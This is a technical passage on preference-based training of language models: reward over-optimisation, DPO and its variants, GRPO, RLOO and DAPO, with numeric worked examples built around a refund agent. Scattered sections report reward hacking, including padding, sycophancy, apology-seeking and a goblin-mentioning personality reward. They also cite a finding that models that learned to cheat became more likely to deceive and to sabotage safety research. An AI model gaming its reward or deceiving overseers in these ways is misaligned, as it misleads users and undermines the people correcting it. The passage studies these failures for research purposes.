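In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's runs, the KL penalty helped less than is usually claimed. It acted like early stopping, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on other settings.

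The fall probably happens because the policy produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the comparisons, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy do not easily explain the fall, because if they were well-behaved noise, optimisation would waste some effort on them but the gold score would keep rising.

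The experiment leaves out another source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what they really want. A labeller who prefers the warm but wrong refund reply would introduce errors into both the gold model and the proxy.

### What later work changed

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support, which the earlier curves had not settled. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data increases the safe divergence by only about 0.7.

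The measurements strongly support diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained only 57.1%. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing replies, not PPO. A team can't copy a safe KL limit from them into a PPO run, because PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in the 2022 experiments.

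The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the eventual decline a structural guarantee when a model optimises a simplified objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a proxy scores every reply too high by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the replies perfectly, so choosing the ones it scores highest does no harm. The decline requires errors that favour replies the policy can learn to produce.

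Optimisation has exposed many such errors. The survey describes models that pad their replies with repeated statements and agree with users who are wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) presents a case study in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

Marking answers against written criteria has not removed over-optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using a cheap language model to mark answers against a list of criteria. When a stronger model judged the same policy, the score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

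Reward hacking has also occurred in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting replies to fine-tune later models. A flaw in the reward can thus pass to the next model through its demonstrations. A later section describes more serious problems caused by rewards based on users' ratings.

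Rogero also reports an Anthropic finding that models that learned to cheat in training became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. An agent that behaves well in test conversations could therefore still behave badly when it has tools and a longer task.

### Ensembles, bounded rewards and other remedies

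An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the results, often by averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the models' errors are unbiased, performance approaches that of the true reward at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, so if five reward models all overrate apologies by half a point, their average does too.

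In an ensemble of reward models, diversity matters more than the number of models. Reward models from different pretraining runs resist reward hacking better than those that differ only in fine-tuning, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, but even they share some faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from different families. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy on mathematics problems still eventually fell as the reward rose.

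Bounding the reward limits what the policy can gain from an extreme score. Fu and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference model's reply from the score of the policy's reply, then passed the difference through the Bradley–Terry formula. A lead of 0.8 becomes 0.69, a lead of 5 becomes 0.993, and increasing the lead to 10 adds less than 0.01. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and several remedies, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The table shows the results after one pass over the prompts. The win rate is against the SFT model and corrects for length, and the last two columns are scores for the first and second turns of short conversations.

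| Training | Win rate | Average length | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.0% | 899 | 5.15 | 3.98 |
| PPO, raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| PPO, clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| PPO, five reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 1,073 | 5.53 | 3.94 |
| PPO, rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 5.75 | 4.01 |
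| PPO, bounded by the Bradley–Terry formula | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.81 | 4.31 |

The clipped reward may have failed because its limits move up as the average reward rises. The comparison with raw-reward PPO probably overstates the benefit of bounding the reward, because these runs used a very weak KL penalty of 0.005. In a separate test, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed under the raw reward, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without bounding.

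The last two columns are also relevant to the claim that this stage improves multi-turn performance. The best PPO run gained 0.66 points on the first turn but only 0.34 on the second, and the merged reward model slightly lowered the second-turn score. Two turns are a very short conversation, but these results give no reason to expect that better single replies will bring equal gains in later turns.

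When the reward is based on written criteria, hiding some of them has a similar effect to bounding the reward. Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut raised the reward every time. Their 8-billion-parameter model finished the science run at about 53%, compared with 46% without hiding, although its peak score was only about 2 points higher. Fu and colleagues likewise found that bounding did little for the best checkpoint and mainly kept performance good for longer. Both methods make it easier to stop training at a good point, but neither makes the reward model better at recognising a good refund reply.

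A team can periodically have people compare the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model on these new comparisons, which would expose a habit such as constant apology. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula predicts a gain from this, but they did not test the prediction.

### Signs of trouble during training

A rising reward with flat or falling human ratings is the clearest warning. To detect it, people who know the shop's rules must regularly rate conversations outside the training data. A stronger model can check more often, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, where one graded the policy every 20 steps. But it should not replace people entirely. In Fu and colleagues' check of 200 comparisons, their model judge agreed with each human annotator only about 75% of the time.

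*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports several early warning signs in the GRPO training of a legal reasoning model. The reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence grew almost eightfold, and by the end of training the answers were 86 words longer on average.

If replies grow longer during training, the added text is worth checking. The best PPO model in the table wrote replies about a third longer than the SFT model's, so growth alone doesn't prove failure. A sudden drop in length can also be a warning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes PPO runs on long reasoning problems in which answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and performance fell too.

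KL divergence normally rises during PPO, so a rise alone is weak evidence of a problem. It becomes worrying when it speeds up or continues without any improvement in ratings. A universal limit would be of little use, because in the legal case accuracy had already dropped by a third while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01.

To check the value model, developers track explained variance, which *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) defines as

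1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

where R is the reward a reply actually earned and V the prediction. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average. In that work, the value model of a 7-billion-parameter tool-using agent started at 0.52 and reached 0.79. Below zero, the predictions add noise to the advantages, and *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign reliably predicts whether the value model helps or hurts.

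Teams often initialise the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but a model trained to score finished replies may score unfinished ones inaccurately. A warm-up before the main run gives it time to adapt. *T1* trains both the policy and the value model during warm-up, then keeps only the value model. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies another fault, in which the value model's predictions stay nearly flat through a reply even where the expected reward changes sharply. If a refund agent's value model had this fault, its prediction would barely change at the word "new", and PPO would have little information about which word to discourage.

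Some failures begin with the choice of data for the value model. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied the common practice of excluding replies that hit the length limit on the grounds that their rewards are noisy. When they excluded these replies from both policy and value training on coding problems, the average reward of completed replies rose while the share of cut-off replies approached 100%. A team that logged only the reward of completed replies would have missed this failure. Keeping the cut-off replies in the value model's training reduced the problem. With two further changes to stabilise the value model, the best scores were 14.9% higher than ordinary PPO's on coding, 2.3% higher on mathematics and 9.5% higher on multi-turn search, in one run per task.

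## Training directly on preference pairs with DPO

DPO trains directly on preference pairs, so it needs only the policy and the frozen reference model, two of the four models that PPO usually involves. Because the pairs are fixed, a team can save memory by computing the reference model's probabilities separately, though *SimPO* (2024) notes that this was not standard practice.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss

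With its normalising term written out, the best policy under RLHF's KL-penalised objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible reply, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that π* maximises the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

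Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two refund replies, the reward model scores them 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better reply gets a weight of 0.5 × e², or 3.69, and the worse one gets 0.5. Dividing each by their sum gives the optimal probabilities, about 88% and 12%. A policy that always gave the better reply would have a higher expected reward, 1 instead of 0.88, but also a larger KL penalty. Its reward minus the penalty would be 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the optimal policy.

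With real replies, nobody can compute Z(x), because it covers every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.28 for the better reply and −0.72 for the worse one. The second term is 0.72 for both, which gives back the rewards of 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels. Putting the policy being trained, π, in place of π* turns the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy:

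L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

In this formula, y_w is the chosen reply, y_l is the rejected reply, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Researchers call β log (π/π_ref) the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term does not affect the predicted preferences or the best policy.

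DPO and RLHF therefore have the same ideal solution. Real training runs use a limited set of preference pairs, though, and several of DPO's problems come from what those pairs don't determine.

### One pair, step by step

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen refund reply a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the chosen reply's log-probability has risen to −38 and the rejected reply's has fallen to −47. These changes of +2 and −5 differ by 7. With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40.

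The gradient shows how each pair moves the policy:

∇L = −β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. The term in square brackets makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor before it is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected reply is preferred. The same factor appears when training a reward model. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.33 after the updates above. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

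When labellers disagree about a pair, their labels push the policy in opposite directions and partly cancel. If 70% prefer the first reply, the net update towards that reply is proportional to 0.7 minus the policy's implied probability that it is preferred, and the update reaches zero when that probability is 0.7. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a general version of this rule for the probability that a reply is preferred over others.

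Most pairs have only one label, however, so the observed preference is 100% and DPO keeps raising the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. Azar and colleagues show that the optimal DPO policy then gives the rejected reply zero probability, however large β is. They suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable because in practice the reward model does not fit such labels perfectly, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect.

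### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Suppose the chosen reply falls to −45 and the rejected one to −57. The changes are −5 and −15, so the gap is 10 and the loss is about 0.31. The loss is now below 0.40, even though the chosen reply is about 148 times less likely than at the start. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other replies, which is harmless if they are just as good, but some may mean the opposite of the chosen reply.

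One reason for displacement is that the chosen reply's log-probability has less room to rise than the rejected reply's has to fall. A chosen reply that starts at 50% can gain at most 0.69, while a rejected reply can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can reach its minimum through the rejected reply's fall alone, whatever happens to the chosen reply. Similar replies make displacement worse, because lowering the probability of "I can refund your new card" also lowers the probability of much of "I can refund your original card".

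When DPO lowers the probability of the rejected reply, it also affects words outside the pair. Lowering a word's probability raises that of its alternatives, the reverse of what SFT does, and the most likely alternative gains most. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting "squeezing effect", in which probability moves from other replies to the one the model is most confident in. For a refund agent, that might be a general apology that no labeller ever compared with another reply.

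Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average across ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this did no harm because other forms such as "yes" became more likely.

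Their explanation for the first case is that a model represents each word as a list of numbers, and DPO moves the output along the difference between the two words' lists. "No" and "Never" have similar lists, so subtracting one from the other removes much of their shared meaning. The difference that remains can favour words that are unrelated to "No" or even opposite in meaning.

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, safety training with DPO greatly reduced how often models refused unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two replies to every request, and the researchers marked refusals as better than compliant answers. Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both replies were refusals, and DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over the other. Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's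 from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

These pairs were sampled from the model itself, so on-policy data do not prevent displacement if the two replies are too alike. To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the two replies. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more pairs were kept. Counting how many edits would turn one reply into the other did not identify the harmful pairs.

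But a drop in the probability of the chosen reply is not always a fault. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen replies first. If that model already writes such replies about as often as they occur in the data, any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. In their summarisation experiments, quality at first improved as the chosen replies became less likely, and declined only later.

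The risk is greater when few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier papers found that DPO reduced performance. The refund rule is similar because it permits only two places to send the money, whereas a reply can be friendly in many ways.

Later methods make the loss depend on how much each reply's log-probability changes, as well as on the gap between the two changes. One such method is Cal-DPO, which *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) describes alongside competing methods. Cal-DPO adds a penalty when either change misses its target. With β at 0.1, the targets are a rise of 5 for the chosen reply and a fall of 5 for the rejected one.

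Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, instead multiply β for each reply by the number of times less likely that reply has become. A fall of 3 in log-probability makes a reply about 20 times less likely, so it counts as about 60. A small fall in the rejected reply's log-probability is then enough to bring the loss near zero, while a fall in the chosen reply's log-probability raises the loss sharply.

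One study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries with both DPO and its own method, SquaredPO. Of the chosen replies that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Chosen replies still lost probability overall under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

### A reply that no pair covers

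Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use an example with three possible replies to show how much preference pairs can leave undetermined. Suppose the agent can offer a refund to the original card, offer a refund to a new card, or end the chat. The reference model never ends the chat, and the only training pair ranks the offer to refund the original card above the offer to refund the new one.

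| Policy | Original card | New card | End the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's optimum | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a and b are the probabilities of the first two replies, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss falls to its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not, regardless of how the remaining probability is distributed. An agent that ended nine chats in ten and gave the first reply in the tenth would therefore have a training loss of zero.

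PPO avoids this result if the reference model gives the third reply a probability of exactly zero and training finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. At that optimum, each reply's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a function of the reward, so the third reply's probability stays at zero.

Language models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, so PPO also needs a reward model that does not greatly overrate rare replies. If the reference model ended one chat in a million and β were 0.1, overrating the reward for ending the chat by about 1.6 would be enough for PPO's optimal policy to end the chat 90% of the time. Still, if the agent starts to end chats during PPO, the reward model scores those replies and the KL penalty applies to them, whereas ordinary DPO never generates them.

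The example shows only that the DPO loss allows this outcome. Whether training reaches it depends on the model and the optimiser, but small experiments suggest it can. Xu and colleagues trained simple networks on eight prompts with eight replies each. DPO raised the probability of some replies outside the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept it low. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on one preference between two short sequences of actions. DPO and two related methods gave substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

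Contradictory labels constrain the policy even less. If one labeller prefers the first of two replies and another prefers the second, the loss is lowest whenever the policy's probabilities for the two replies differ from the reference model's by the same factor, even if the policy almost never produces either reply.

### Choosing β, the pairs and an SFT term

With a larger β, the policy needs to move less to reach the same loss. For example, the loss is 0.40 at a gap of 7 when β is 0.1, but at a gap of 1.4 when β is 0.5. Because pairs with a single label keep pushing the policy, though, β mainly affects how quickly it moves, and the learning rate and length of training matter at least as much.

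The pairs determine what the model learns to tell apart. Xu and colleagues tested this on a safety dataset with Llama-2-7B. With a reference model fine-tuned only on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's safe replies before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both replies were unsafe raised it to 80.8% and also made the model more helpful. Also removing pairs in which both replies were safe raised it to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell below its level before any filtering.

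For the refund agent, a pair in which both replies break the rule teaches the model to prefer one violation over another, so it is usually sensible to remove the pair. Pairs in which both replies follow the rule can still teach clarity or tone. A team should keep some of these, particularly where the replies differ clearly, and check that the trained agent does not break the rule more often.

The simplest protection against displacement is to add an SFT term, which penalises making the chosen reply unlikely. In the worked example, the DPO loss alone is 0.40 for the first outcome, in which the chosen reply became more likely, and 0.31 for the second, in which it became 148 times less likely. With an SFT term of −0.05 times the chosen reply's log-probability, the first outcome has the lower total loss, at 0.40 + 1.90 = 2.30 compared with 0.31 + 2.25 = 2.56 for the second.

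In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding an SFT term to the loss kept refusals from falling, but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely stopped the chosen replies from becoming less likely, but the model still got worse at some unrelated tasks outside the training data.

### Fresh pairs from the current model

Iterative DPO uses new preference pairs in each round instead of a fixed set. The current agent writes several replies to each customer message, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring reply becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The team trains the agent on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and the updated agent writes the replies for the next round. In online DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, the agent generates new pairs at every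 training step.

Fresh pairs can cover replies missing from the original file. If the agent starts ending chats, a low score can make such a reply the rejected half of a new pair. Pairing the best and worst of several replies should also give a clearer contrast than pairing two random samples. The team can skip a message if all the replies to it are nearly the same.

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on the safety dataset, starting from the model fine-tuned on safe replies and using the latest DPO model as the reference in each round. The share of safe answers was 86.7% after the first round and 99.7% after the second. However, in every round the model was less helpful than one trained with DPO on the original pairs from the same starting point.

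Iterative DPO again requires a reward model or another judge, and the judge's errors enter the pairs. Resetting the reference model each round also lets the policy move further from the original SFT model than it would in a single round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently outperformed DPO on fixed data, but describes the repeated generation and labelling as computationally intensive.

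### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, sets a fixed target for the gap between the two replies. Its loss is

(gap − 1/(2β))²

where the gap is again the difference between the two changes in log-probability. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so the gaps of 7 and 10 in the worked example are both too large and IPO would narrow them. This makes β effective even when every label points the same way. If the reference model gives two replies equal probability and labellers always prefer the first, DPO's optimum is 100% for any β. IPO's is 62% with β at 1 and 99% with β at 0.1.

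However, IPO does not require the chosen reply to become more likely. If the log-probability of the chosen reply fell by 5 and that of the rejected reply fell by 10, the gap would also be 5 and the loss zero. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) replaces pairs with single replies labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists whose work on how people weigh gains and losses inspired it. It suits a shop that has customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no comparisons between replies. For each reply, KTO assigns a value:

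Good reply: λ_D × σ(β(log ratio − z₀))

Bad reply: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − log ratio))

The log ratio is the reply's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and training maximises the average value. The baseline z₀ is a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and serves the same role as the rejected reply in DPO. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a team correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each good example 10 to 15 times as heavily as a bad one when there are ten bad examples for every good one. They also suggest a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's.

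KTO gives little weight to examples that the policy already gets very right or very wrong, which limits the damage from mislabelled replies. But if the agent strongly favours sending money wherever customers ask, KTO may discount correct examples of the refund rule as if they were noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data when a model learns too little.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, removes the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives its reward as

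(β / number of tokens) × log π(y | x)

SimPO scores each reply by β times its average log-probability per token under the current model. Averaging prevents a short reply from scoring higher merely because it has fewer token probabilities to multiply together. The loss also includes a set margin by which the chosen reply should outscore the rejected one. DPO's loss measures only changes since the reference model, so it can be low on a pair even though the model is still much more likely to write the rejected reply. SimPO instead compares the current probabilities, which determine what the model writes. Without a reference model, though, its loss does not penalise moving away from the SFT model, so the team must limit that movement by other means.

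Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. A later section covers controlled comparisons of these methods with each other and with PPO.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can still rise and then fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured this with DPO, IPO and SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β for each method. They then recorded how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

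For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was less affected. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods. The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for PPO fitted these results well, though a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well.

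Length explained part of the problem, as it can with a reward model, and smaller models relied on it more than larger ones. But correcting the objective for length did not stop the rise and fall, so the policies must also have exploited other features of the data.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χPO, a method with a stronger penalty. The usual KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, while the added penalty grows with the ratio itself. If a reply's probability goes from one in a million to 90%, the logarithm is about 14 but the ratio is 900,000. χPO replaces the logarithm of the ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, as set out in *SquareχPO* (2025).

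Pipano and colleagues compared this method with DPO and SquaredPO in their summarisation experiment. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the starting model.

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Both alternatives greatly reduced the damage from training too long, but neither produced a model that was clearly better than the starting one. DPO scored highest after one pass, although its lead was not statistically significant. These runs used a β of only 0.01, so they provide little evidence of how fast DPO would decline under a stronger constraint.

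A team cannot find the peak by watching the training loss. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' runs with DPO and SLiC, summary quality had little relationship with either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) identifies two better warning signs, both based on the model's most likely next tokens. One is a fall in entropy over these tokens, as the model concentrates on fewer of them. The other is a fall in their combined probability, as more probability goes to unlikely tokens.

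These signs do not show whether a reply is correct. For the refund agent, the team should save several checkpoints during the first pass, including one before a quarter of the pass is complete. It can then have each checkpoint answer new refund requests and count how often the agent offers to send the money to the right place.

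## GRPO and other later methods of policy optimisation

GRPO has no value model, so it avoids the memory use and errors of PPO's. Like PPO, it trains on the current model's own replies. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek also used it for the general-purpose model described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### Four replies to one customer

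For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies, and a reward model or a program scores them. GRPO computes the advantage of each reply from its reward rᵢ and the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the refund agent writes four replies to the customer who wants her money on a new card. A reply gets a reward of 1 if it offers only permitted destinations and 0 otherwise. If two replies get 1 and two get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one reply gets 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so that reply has an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three have about −0.58 each. If all four replies get the same reward, whether 1 or 0, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal from the reward.

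These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does in its analysis of such groups. Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give +1.5 and −0.5 in the second case.

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, then updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective. It therefore lacks PPO's estimate of which tokens mattered. If a reply checks the customer's identity correctly and then names the wrong card, GRPO discourages both steps equally. This error partly averages out over many groups, because correct identity checks also appear in replies that receive a reward of 1.

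GRPO also takes the KL penalty out of the reward and adds it to the loss as a separate term for each token:

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

The term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Before scaling by the strength of the penalty, the term is 0.19 for a token that has become twice as likely and 0.31 for one that has become half as likely.

In the PPO section's 8-billion-parameter example, dropping the value model cuts memory from about 290 gigabytes to about 160. If a program supplies the reward and the team also drops the KL penalty, only the policy remains in memory, and the total falls to about 128 gigabytes. *DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. That argument is weaker for a refund agent, whose SFT model already has a suitable tone that the reward may not measure.

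GRPO saves memory, but Lambert notes that it often uses far more replies per prompt than PPO, since each reply's advantage depends entirely on the others. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 replies per question. Its reinforcement learning stage raised the SFT model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH test.

### RLOO and the choice of baseline

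GRPO compares each reply with its group's average, which includes that reply. A good reply raises this average, so its advantage is slightly too small. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this bias by comparing each reply with the average of the others. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) proposed RLOO as a simpler replacement for PPO in RLHF.

The correction is small. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages equal the group advantages, before division by the standard deviation, multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of replies. With four replies, every advantage is a third larger, and changing the learning rate could have the same effect. Dividing by the standard deviation has a bigger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

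| Rewards | GRPO | GRPO without the division | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.67, +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards as a source of difficulty bias, and omits it in its own version, Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* warns that the division can let prompts the model almost always or almost never gets right dominate the updates. The division does increase the relative influence of these prompts, but not by that much. In a group of eight answers, an even split between right and wrong still has about 1.5 times the total influence of a 7–1 split under GRPO, compared with about 2.3 times without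 the division.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the team wants. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, while Dr. GRPO maximises p itself. Under GRPO's objective, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. That extra weight on rare failures could be useful for a refund rule that the agent must almost never break.

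Ahmadian and colleagues also question whether PPO's other components are necessary. They argue that an SFT model already concentrates its probability on a few likely tokens, so training is stable enough to treat a whole reply as one action. In their runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did not noticeably harm learning. RLOO outperformed both PPO and DPO on summaries and chat replies. Those tasks gave one reward for a single reply, so the argument is harder to apply to a conversation in which the customer responds.

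### DAPO: wasted groups and long replies

As the agent improves, more groups contain replies that all earn the same reward. If it is right 95% of the time, all the replies are right in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of 16. DAPO, short for decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation, discards these groups and keeps generating until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. With four replies and 95% accuracy, it generates about five groups to get one it can use. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions about the extra computation, though *DAPO* reports that its own run reached the same performance sooner.

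*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. At 95% accuracy, a correct reply is only 0.05 better than average, but in a mixed group of four its advantage before division is at least 0.25. The zeros in the discarded groups would have offset this, so it is unclear how much the bias harms training overall.

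DAPO also changes the weight of each token. GRPO averages over the tokens of each reply before averaging over replies. If a wrong reply has an advantage of −1, each of its tokens carries a weight of −0.01 when the reply is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. A long, evasive apology is therefore discouraged less per token than a short wrong answer. DAPO gives every token in the batch equal weight, while Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the reply's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the same length bias in several open-source versions of PPO.

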